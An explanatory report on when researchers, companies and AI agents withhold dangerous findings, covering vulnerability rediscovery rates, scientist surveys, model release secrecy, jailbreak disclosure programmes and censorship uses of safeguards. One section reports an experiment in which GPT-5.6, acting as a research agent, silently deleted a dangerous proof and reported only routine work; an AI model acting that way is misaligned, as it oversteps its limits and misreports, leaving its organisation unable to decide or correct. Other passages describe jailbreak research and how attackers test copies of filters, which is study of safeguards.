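Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often secret flaws are rediscovered. RAND obtained records of more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group that builds them, which it called BUSBY. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public at the end of 2016. RAND calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that outsiders had found and disclosed over different lengths of time. The median was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods, and the share over the whole 14 years was 40%.

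RAND also estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, although a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. This average is hard to reconcile with the 5.76%, because if every flaw faced the same constant risk, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% became public within a year. The gap may arise partly because the yearly figures varied widely and 5.76% is their median, which gives no extra weight to the worst years. Anyone deciding whether to keep a flaw secret should therefore treat 5.76% as a low estimate, even for this group's flaws.

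Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported to the makers of four products. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw before the public learned of it. The overall rate was 12.7%, but it varied by product:

- Android: 77 of 352 flaws, or 21.9%
- Firefox: 14%
- Chrome: 195 of 1,798 flaws, or 10.8%
- OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library: 2 of 57 flaws

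These figures correct the first version of the paper, from July 2017, which put the rate at 15% to 20%, as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported. Prompted by reviewers' comments, Herr and colleagues checked the data by hand and found that Chrome's database labelled some flaws as duplicates when the same person or automated tool had reported them twice. The revised rates are still above most earlier estimates, which included just under 8% for Microsoft products and 4.6% for Chrome.

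| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose flaws? | One private group's | Those reported to the makers of four products |
| What counts as rediscovery? | An outsider finds the flaw and discloses it | A second party reports it before the public learns of it |
| Over what time? | A year, for the main figure | From the first report until the flaw becomes public |
| Main result | 5.76% | 12.7% |
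| Main weakness | Small sample from an unnamed source | No data from Apple, Microsoft or Cisco |

The difference comes partly from who was looking for flaws. People who report flaws for money or credit often search the same popular products with similar automated tools. RAND suggests that groups building exploits for private use look for different flaws and use different methods. Herr and colleagues also counted flaws found by both Google's automated testing system and an outsider, arguing that attackers can use such tools too.

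The gap between RAND's yearly median of 5.76% and the 12.7% figure is wider than it looks, because the 12.7% usually covers much less than a year. In Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so at least 6.5% of the flaws had a second finder within 30 days. If that rate held all year, each flaw would be rediscovered about 0.8 times a year, compared with about 0.06 times at RAND's median. Herr and colleagues also found that rediscovery levelled off after a few months, but a flaw left the count once its patch was public, so the levelling off does not mean that people had stopped looking.

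Neither rate measures the danger directly. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND estimated how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry about hostile agencies that find a flaw and tell nobody. Herr and colleagues' data have the same limitation because they cover only people who reported what they found. Herr and colleagues do mention some evidence from a leak of NSA tools, where attackers had already been using one of five serious flaws before it leaked. That is 20%, but five flaws are far too few for a reliable rate, and nobody outside the agency knows how the leaked flaws compare with the rest of its collection.

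### What the 2026 figures show

AI companies and security researchers widely believe that rediscovery has become more common, but the recent evidence is much weaker than the figures from 2017. Anthropic reported a rising rate but gave no number. The overlapping reports of the PHP flaws show how quickly rediscovery can happen, but not how common it is, because people noticed the case partly because of the overlap.

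Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's September 2026 analysis found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer over a network. In the earlier models, this could raise the harm that each flaw does once attackers have it, but the finding does not show how often attackers rediscover flaws. The result may also partly reflect researchers using AI tools on software where such flaws are common.

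Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Much of the decline therefore came before the models that prompted the shorter deadlines of 2026. These averages include only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so they do not describe the typical flaw.

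Attackers sometimes start before the vendor announces a flaw. The security company GreyNoise looked for surges in scanning and attacks against particular products between mid-December 2025 and late March 2026. Rankiteo's *Ivanti, SonicWall and Cisco* reports that vendors disclosed a flaw within three weeks of nearly half of these surges, with a median gap of 11 days. GreyNoise presents the surges as a possible early warning.

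The figures do not show that the attackers already knew about the flaws. A vendor that discloses one flaw a month on average, at irregular times, has about a 50% chance of disclosing one in any three-week period. Chance alone would also produce a median of about 11 days, the middle of that period. To show that surges predict disclosures, GreyNoise would need to compare the weeks after surges with ordinary weeks for the same vendors.

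There is clearer evidence that exploits now take less time to build. RAND found that BUSBY, a group of specialists, needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. About 71% of its exploits took a month or less, and 10% took more than 90 days. Calif's AI-assisted WeChat exploit took about two days. That is a single case, not an average, but inexperience does not explain BUSBY's longer times.

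### What restriction cost researchers

Dias and colleagues measured one drawback of security rules in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010). The two laws restricted who could work with certain dangerous microbes and imposed new controls on laboratories. The researchers counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the laws did not cover.

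Research on both regulated microbes grew after 2002, with more scientists publishing papers and more institutions working together. But authors also came and went faster than in the comparison field, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research funding as before. A count of papers alone would not show these signs of harm from the laws.

The laws may not have caused all of that increase. Some of the extra biodefence money after 2001 paid for buildings and vaccine development rather than papers. Rapid growth can also make research temporarily less efficient, because new laboratories have to hire and train people. The laws controlled microbes rather than publications, so the study shows the cost of doing research under security rules, not what readers lose when authors withhold a finding.

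Gross comes closer to measuring that loss in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), a study of the American patent system in the Second World War. The Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 applications, mostly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or seeking a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war.

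Gross found that the orders largely kept the inventions out of public view, but also led to fewer later inventions that built on them and held back commercial use. The biologists who worry that data controls will delay unexpected discoveries are describing the same kind of loss. Such losses are normally invisible, but Gross could look for them because the orders ended together and left a record of what had been secret.

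The comparison has two weaknesses. Officials chose which inventions to keep secret based on their military value, and demand for military technology changed abruptly in 1945, so these fields might have developed differently from others even without secrecy. The orders also delayed patents, so some inventors may have failed to find investors because they had no patent to show, rather than because other engineers could not read about their work.

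### What the counts leave out

None of these studies can count the attacks that secrecy prevented. If a researcher withholds a flaw and no attack follows, secrecy may have prevented one, or attackers may never have been interested. The honeypot data suggest that attackers are often uninterested, since 284 of the 328 flaws drew no recorded attack. But preventing a rare attack could matter more than hundreds of harmless publications.

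Researchers also withhold the findings that worry them most, such as the botulinum sequence in 2013 or the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, and there are few similarly dangerous published findings to compare these with. Samples of supposedly secret flaws leave out the ones that stayed secret. Arora and colleagues took theirs from a public database, so someone later disclosed every flaw they counted as secret.

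Anthropic's new policy may allow a fairer comparison of longer and shorter deadlines. Flaws that Anthropic reports just after the change will get a shorter deadline than those it reports just before. The two groups should otherwise be similar, unless Anthropic rushes or delays its reports to suit the new rule. Comparing them could show whether a shorter deadline speeds up patches and whether it leads to more recorded attacks. The comparison would still not reveal attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet.

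Even a perfect study of this kind would apply mainly to flaws that someone can fix. In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, full disclosure made attacks start and end earlier, and the earlier end probably depended on defences. If a paper describes a virus with no vaccine or treatment, publication could make attacks start earlier without making them end earlier. There is a hint of this in software. In the honeypot study, attackers went after 24% of the flaws that vendors never patched, compared with 14% of all flaws in the sample.

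## What researchers and AI agents do with findings they think dangerous

Editors can count the risky papers they reject, but they never see the ones that worried researchers decided not to write. Occasionally people notice that papers are missing. American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940, and two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov took the gap in the journals as a sign that they were working on a bomb. But a single biologist who drops a project leaves no such gap, so the only practical way to learn about these decisions is to ask researchers.

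Surveys suggest that some life scientists have held back work for fear of misuse, although scientists who refuse to share data usually do so because of competition or lack of time. AI agents now make discoveries too, and in November 2026 three researchers tested whether agents would report dangerous ones.

### Life scientists who changed their work

The National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) jointly ran the main survey on fear of misuse, reported in the Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009). AAAS emailed a random sample of 10,000 of its life-science members between August and October 2007. Only 1,570 of them, about 16%, completed the questionnaire.

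In a survey analyzed in the National Academies' *Additional Data and Analysis*, 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the question (15%) said they had changed how they ran their research out of concern that something from it "might be deliberately misused to facilitate bioterrorism". Some had decided against a project, ended a collaboration or kept results to themselves. They mostly acted while planning the work, choosing partners or first discussing results, before there was a manuscript for an editor to review. Some members of the committee that oversaw the analysis had expected fewer people to report changes, because they knew of few manuscripts that authors had altered or withheld.

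The 15% may be too high, because scientists who work with dangerous microbes had more reason to answer. The National Research Council's *Approach* explains that AAAS separated names from answers to protect respondents, so nobody could check how respondents differed from people who didn't reply. But even if nobody else had changed anything, the 260 scientists who had would be 2.6% of everyone contacted. That is far above the share of manuscripts that journals flagged, although a scientist who writes dozens of papers may have changed only one.

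Not all of these changes kept dangerous knowledge from attackers. A few respondents described foreigners as a security risk, and the committee worried that some scientists were overreacting by ending collaborations and excluding foreigners from their laboratories. New laws had also made work with certain microbes more burdensome, which may have given some respondents another reason to drop projects.

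The respondents were much less willing to support restrictions on everyone.

| Proposal | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Lead researchers should make the first assessment of whether their work is dual-use | 87% |
| Journals should have policies on publishing dual-use research | 57% |
| Access to certain microbes and toxins should be more restricted | 47% |
| Findings should be classified according to their dual-use potential | 28% |
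| The federal government should oversee dual-use research more closely | 26% |
| Authors or editors should alter or remove some methods or findings | 22% |
| There should be limits on publishing some findings | 21% |

More than half of respondents actively opposed limits on publication and cuts to papers, even though on average they saw a 28% chance that dual-use research would help someone carry out a bioterrorist attack within five years. Half named the internet as the most likely place for a person with college-level training to find enough information, compared with 40% who named journal articles. Three quarters thought such attacks were rare mainly because attackers preferred other methods, and only 46% considered lack of knowledge a significant barrier. People with these views have little reason to think that cutting a methods section would prevent an attack.

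A minority of these scientists had changed what they did, but few wanted to impose the same restraint on their colleagues. Merton's norm of openness was still in place, and some people were making private exceptions to it. In three focus groups held before the survey, many participants were also reluctant to give up transparency for more security, including some who considered misuse a pressing concern.

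The respondents preferred that researchers assess their own work, but this depends on researchers recognising the danger. Rappert cites many studies in which relatively few practising scientists knew that their work could be used destructively, and notes that researchers also have a conflict of interest in judging it. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of life-science journals in which one editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use without having heard the term. A scientist who doesn't see the danger will truthfully report having withheld nothing, so surveys of withholding count only researchers who noticed a danger.

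### Geneticists who refused to share

A survey of geneticists published by Campbell and colleagues in 2002 shows how common withholding data is when fear of misuse has little to do with it. They received answers from 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). About 64% of the eligible scientists replied, four times the response rate in the bioterrorism survey.

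In a survey, 47% of geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or further information about published work had been refused at least once in the previous three years. They could read the papers but couldn't always get what they needed to check or build on them.

Of the geneticists who admitted refusing a request, 80% cited the effort involved, 64% wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. KevinMD's *medical scientists share data* (2011) adds that respondents worried little about the commercial value of their results, because their data-sharing agreements already limited commercial use. A rise in refusals in a dual-use field would therefore be poor evidence that its members had become afraid of misuse.

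Only 12% of the geneticists said they had refused a request, while 47% said they had been refused. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports a similar gap in a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences. In that survey, 23% had been refused something they requested in connection with published research, while 7.9% had refused a request about their own. The gap exists partly because one laboratory can refuse many people, and people who make more requests have more chances to be refused. But people may also forget that they refused someone or prefer not to admit it.

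The bioterrorism survey could be biased in the opposite direction. Unlike refusing a colleague, which looks selfish, dropping a dangerous project looks responsible, so respondents may have cited precaution for some decisions they made mostly for other reasons. The people who would have received the withheld results were not asked a matching question, and most would not have known they had missed anything.

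Scientists may also learn from their teachers to withhold data. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists admitted withholding data, though the questions probably covered more kinds of withholding. Those who withheld data were more likely to have been discouraged from sharing during their training and to have industry ties beyond research funding, such as consulting work or company shares.

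### Machine-learning researchers and review before publication

In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full version of GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The team contacted 3,030 people, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. It also used public information to compare respondents with a sample of those who did not reply, a comparison that AAAS had ruled out. Respondents were more likely to work in universities (80% against 68%) and to be doctoral students (33% against 20%), so the results lean towards academics and younger researchers.

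Taking into account the time it would require of researchers, 59% of the survey's respondents agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of potentially harmful work, but only 20% agreed strongly. The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication for at least an hour, in a discussion that includes the lead and senior authors and could change what the institution publishes. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety research or wanted it to have a higher priority.

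An institution could hold such a discussion about every paper and still publish everything, so the result is more comparable to the 57% of life scientists who wanted journals to have a policy than to the 21% who wanted limits on publication. Zhang and colleagues did not ask directly whether researchers should withhold dangerous work.

One survey asked researchers how openly they should share seven parts of a project. While 84% thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of the methods, only 22% thought the same of the trained model, which outsiders can use most easily. Most respondents wanted to encourage the sharing of code, data and models without requiring it. Danger is only one possible reason for not requiring researchers to share a trained model, which can also be expensive to produce and valuable to an employer. But academics and industry researchers gave similar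 answers, which counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation.

These opinions date from before AI systems could find software flaws or prove theorems, so they show where the field started better than what it thinks now. Some of the survey's answers were also easy to give. For example, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on weapons that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The year before the survey, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against their company's work on a military AI project, but signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

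### AI agents with a dangerous finding

Researchers can put an AI agent in the situation and observe what it does instead of asking what it would do. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) did this with GPT-5.6 and Astra from OpenAI, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Each model played an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery. The prompt stated that no human could find it in a lifetime. The agent had to report its progress to an organisation, could send no other message, and was told that these reports often leaked to the military.

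Each prompt listed one main finding and two or three additional ones, all from mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers tried eight main findings in each field, five of them dual-use. No prompt described a finding as dangerous or mentioned weapons or misuse. One mathematics prompt, for example, stated only that the agent had proved a fast method of factoring and verified it on 4096-bit inputs. The agent had to recognise for itself that such a method would break RSA encryption.

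GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the episodes it also deleted the result. In one mathematical episode, an agent deleted the only copy of a factoring proof, read through the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. In another report, however, GPT-5.6 described the factoring method, warned that the method undermined RSA and recommended treating it as the highest priority.

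The other three models rarely deleted the finding, and when they did, they always disclosed the deletion in the report. The organisation then knew that something was missing and could ask about it. An agent that deletes a result and reports only the routine work decides what happens to that result without its employers knowing there was a decision to make. A biologist who keeps a result out of a journal, by contrast, has usually told the rest of the laboratory.

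If both of GPT-5.6's figures cover the same episodes, the model omitted the finding but kept the file in about 36% of them. This is much milder than deleting the file, because the organisation could still publish the finding later. Deletion removes that option, permanently if the prompt was right that no human could repeat the discovery.

### How far the experiment applies to real research

The scenario's prompt ruled out rediscovery by humans, which made the case for secrecy unusually strong. Real agents can't rule it out, as the overlapping reports of the PHP flaws suggest. An agent that conceals such a flaw may delay attackers by only a few weeks, while the people who could have fixed it never hear about it.

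The prompt also ruled out the compromises that human researchers use. The agent could not report privately to those who could fix the problem, ask for an embargo or consult anyone. It had only one message, which was likely to reach an army. If the agent had said that it had a method but withheld it, it would have come closest to what Anthropic and OpenAI did with their encryption findings. With fast factoring, however, even the knowledge that a method exists is an idea hazard.

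The 93% therefore applies to reports written under a threat of leaks, not to ordinary research. Measuring the threat's effect would require running the same prompts with and without it. The discoveries were also invented. A model may recognise an artificial scenario and respond as it would to a story, and deleting a file that contains no real proof destroys nothing of value. Fast factoring is also an extreme case, so the result is little guide to what an agent would do with a modest improvement to a virus model or one more browser flaw.

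The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all four faced the same kind of scenario. GPT-5.6 and Astra come from the same company, yet GPT-5.6 often deleted the finding and Astra rarely did. A laboratory that replaces one with the other could change what its agents withhold from it without anyone deciding on a policy.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. However, a vote among a hundred copies of GPT-5.6 would correct few mistakes, because copies of one model are likely to share its habits.

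Self-censorship can be easier to study in AI agents than in human researchers because agents' work can leave a complete record. The life scientists who dropped projects in 2007 are known only from their anonymous answers. An organisation that logs what its agents read, write and delete, and keeps the log where they cannot change it, can find a missing result and decide for itself whether to publish it.

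## AI models, safety tools and attack research

AI companies were withholding their own work long before their agents could make discoveries. They have usually cited either the danger of misuse or the pressure of competition.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam. It expected some researchers to reproduce the model anyway, but hoped that withholding these materials would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss when to publish.

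OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. Four research organisations studied the model's risks, some under agreements that gave them early access. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

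OpenAI also monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no strong evidence that anyone had attempted it, though governments and skilled criminals would have been harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, OpenAI's warning was a small attention hazard, because it led people to talk about the misuse it warned of.

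*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes a divided reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2. Some researchers admired the caution, while others accused OpenAI of fear-mongering and suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". Several groups followed its example. The start-up AI21 Labs released a text generator only as large as those already public, and Connor Leahy, a student who had replicated the full GPT-2, decided not to publish his version to support responsible release. But much of the blame fell on OpenAI for withholding its work, which suggests that the openness norm still held in 2019.

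### GPT-4 and the secret recipe

In March 2023 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 but kept secret how it had made the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models became more dangerous.

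A company protects its income from a model by hiding how it was built, but gives up that income if it withholds the model itself. OpenAI sold GPT-4 to the public, so fear of what users would do with it can't explain why the company kept those details secret. OpenAI might have feared that a careless rival would build a similar model, but Sutskever's answer suggests it worried more about losing its lead.

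### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general sale. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that only the consortium of technology companies in Project Glasswing received it. Anthropic still published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first such document it had published for a model that customers could not buy.

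The aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Six weeks after the launch, Risky Bulletin reported that Anthropic and its partners had found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. They had confirmed more than 1,500 serious ones, but developers had patched only about 100. GPT-2's delayed release had not given defenders a comparable list of flaws to fix.

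Anthropic widened the programme in early June and promised models of this class to all customers within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026). That would give defenders a much shorter head start than the 168 days favoured in Landolt and colleagues' model. Access to the Mythos models themselves stayed narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists later versions that only vetted organisations could use. It also lists an interruption to Mythos 5 that ended for a set of US organisations when the government gave its approval. Since then, the government has been partly responsible for who gets access.

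Anthropic also had a commercial interest in restricting access. It announced the wider programme a day after disclosing plans to sell shares to the public, and describing a model as too dangerous for general sale is good advertising. Google Cloud was already offering Mythos Preview to selected customers, as Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in April. But fear of misuse explains the choice of partners better than profit does. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

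Some employees at AI companies now want to go further and keep the most powerful models in-house permanently. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who describe a debate about this within Anthropic and OpenAI. Part of the worry is that the companies can't control these models, which is a separate problem from misuse by outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A permanent restriction could also benefit a company commercially, because it could sell products built with a model that its rivals couldn't use.

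### What companies hide

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The decline is partly due to revised criteria and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But scores also fell sharply for several companies assessed in both years, including Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% the year before.

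The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models. Little of this would help someone misuse a chatbot. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Such figures are more useful to competitors, who can use them to estimate what a model cost to make. Lists of training data are also useful to copyright owners, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Fear of liability may explain some of the secrecy.

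A downloadable model is the easiest kind of release to misuse, because anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let anyone download their models' weights, yet averaged only 30 points. A company that publishes its weights but hides its training data is probably not acting mainly out of fear of misuse. IBM also releases its weights and scored 95, so releasing weights does not require secrecy about everything else.

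The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that the embargo was aimed at competitors. Embargoes in software security also delay publication, but they do so to allow time for repairs.

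Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing the weaknesses in OpenAI's models might have helped attackers, but the poor results would mostly have embarrassed Google.

These rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Of the departing researchers and engineers the research firm Zeki tracked in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki suggested to Fortune that stricter publication rules had made DeepMind less attractive. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wan and colleagues put all four companies in the same middle group for transparency. Pay and the chance to work on a leading model may have mattered more.

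### Auditing software and misuse filters

Developers share auditing software more freely than most other safety work. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, in which one AI model holds long simulated conversations with the model under test and another searches the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour. Outsiders can use these tools to check a company's claims, and other researchers don't have to build their own.

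Companies keep more of their own testing private. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. A company can have a good reason to withhold details, because a developer who knows the exact scenarios can train a model to pass them, as with published test sets. But the company usually decides alone what to leave out, and leaving out details can also hide a weak test.

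A misuse filter is a program, often a smaller AI model, that checks users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. Meta has published the weights of its Llama Guard filters since 2023, and OpenAI released a filter called gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. Small developers can use these instead of training their own. Companies share less about the filters that protect their own products. In 2025 Anthropic published test results and its method for training filters against requests about weapons, but did not release the filters.

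The case for this secrecy depends on how easily an attacker can experiment, as in Swire's model of disclosure. An attacker with a copy of the filter can privately test thousands of disguised requests. If the filter runs only on the company's servers, each attempt leaves a record, and the company can close the attacker's account. OpenAI once accepted this risk when it released a detector alongside the full GPT-2. The detector recognised about 95% of the model's text, and OpenAI acknowledged that access to it would help people evade detection.

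A company can be open about a filter's limits without publishing the filter. Hall and colleagues recommend that AI developers follow the computer security practice of stating precisely which threats a system is and is not meant to resist. Such a statement would point attackers towards the gaps, but without it, a school or hospital that buys the model does not know which threats it must guard against itself.

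### Research on attacks

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give an answer that its safeguards should block. Academic researchers publish many general jailbreak methods. For example, in 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University released an automated attack and its code after telling the companies whose models were affected. The team developed the attack on models that anyone could download, but it often worked on commercial chatbots too.

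Researchers are more likely to withhold the exact prompts and the model's dangerous answers, especially for attacks that could reveal how to make weapons. Sometimes they choose to do this themselves, but often the company decides, because researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to join a programme that accepts such reports.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply and sign an agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws the company had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws.

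These agreements exist because criminals could use an attack before the company fixes it. That risk justifies an embargo until the fix, but not permanent silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They also suggest that fear of liability discourages companies from accepting reports at all, because a record of a known danger could later help someone sue. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a report of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain the lack of a further response, but so could a shortage of staff to handle reports.

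Both authors have a stake in better reporting. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for AI companies, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks. But a broader survey supports their main complaint. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

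Of the policies that addressed AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a model or its abilities by querying it, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. Model extraction threatens the company's property, while a jailbreak may harm people who have never used the product. The difference may also arise because a company can more easily decide whether someone has stolen a model than whether an answer is harmful.

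### Which flaws a company can fix

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can change a filter and protect every copy at once. Users have nothing to install, so there is no patch gap. A short embargo should therefore work better for a hosted chatbot than for most software, if the company can find a fix. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples.

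As with biological models, nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer can still publish a safer version, but users may keep the old one.

An embargo on an attack against such a model therefore has no natural end. It may also protect less than it seems to, because anyone who can retrain the model may not need the jailbreak. The stronger reason to delay publication is that the same attack may work on hosted models, whose owners can still fix them. The researcher then has to warn several companies, which risks a leak like those in the PHP case. Waiting for every company also means that the slowest one determines when the researcher can publish.

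### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed adapting coordinated disclosure from software to AI and including problems that are not security flaws, such as biased answers. A 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues developed best practices for third-party reports and the infrastructure to handle them. Researchers in the same line of work also called for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, since looking for harmful answers can break a company's terms of use. Two British government bodies considered reward programmes for finding jailbreaks a useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

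In July 2026 Longpre and others released FLARE-AI, a free system for sending one report of an AI flaw to everyone affected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. They consulted companies including Anthropic and Google, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through the demonstration version.

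Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose adding an independent body that would judge how serious each flaw is, warn every affected company and set a limited embargo, much as CERT does for software. By August 2026 companies had only partly adopted these ideas.

| Proposal | Adoption by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can report a jailbreak | Anthropic allows this for cyberattacks on Claude Fable 5; programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require an application |
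| Researchers can publish after a fix | Anthropic's cyber programme allows this once the timing is agreed; the weapons programmes require consent |
| Companies publish how they judge severity | Anthropic and several partners have done so for cyberattacks |
| One report reaches every affected company | FLARE-AI delivers to a few organisations |

Anthropic's cyber programme is the most open of these. The company set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the danger, explains why Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons. Another possible explanation is that a leaked jailbreak for biological weapons could do harm that no software patch would limit, so Anthropic has more reason to be strict there. But this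 does not explain why researchers must stay silent about attacks that no longer work.

### Safety methods used for censorship

The exploiters discussed so far are outsiders trying to get past a safeguard. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) consider governments and developers who use the safeguards themselves to do harm. Alignment methods make a model behave as its developer intends, so a method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

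| Method | Intended use | Use for censorship or manipulation | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Remove unsafe or private material | Chinese companies remove text containing politically sensitive keywords | Control of training and a great deal of computing |
| Training after the model is built | Teach it to refuse dangerous requests | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them political | Access to the weights and moderate to high expertise |
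| Controls while the model runs | Give it safety instructions and block harmful answers | Changes to Grok's instructions moved its answers towards Elon Musk's views | Access to the running system and little expertise |

Ball and Hackemann recognise that societies disagree about which speech is harmful. They count a use as clear misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people and harms users who can't see or challenge it. Their examples show that governments and companies already censor or steer models. In one example, reporters watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

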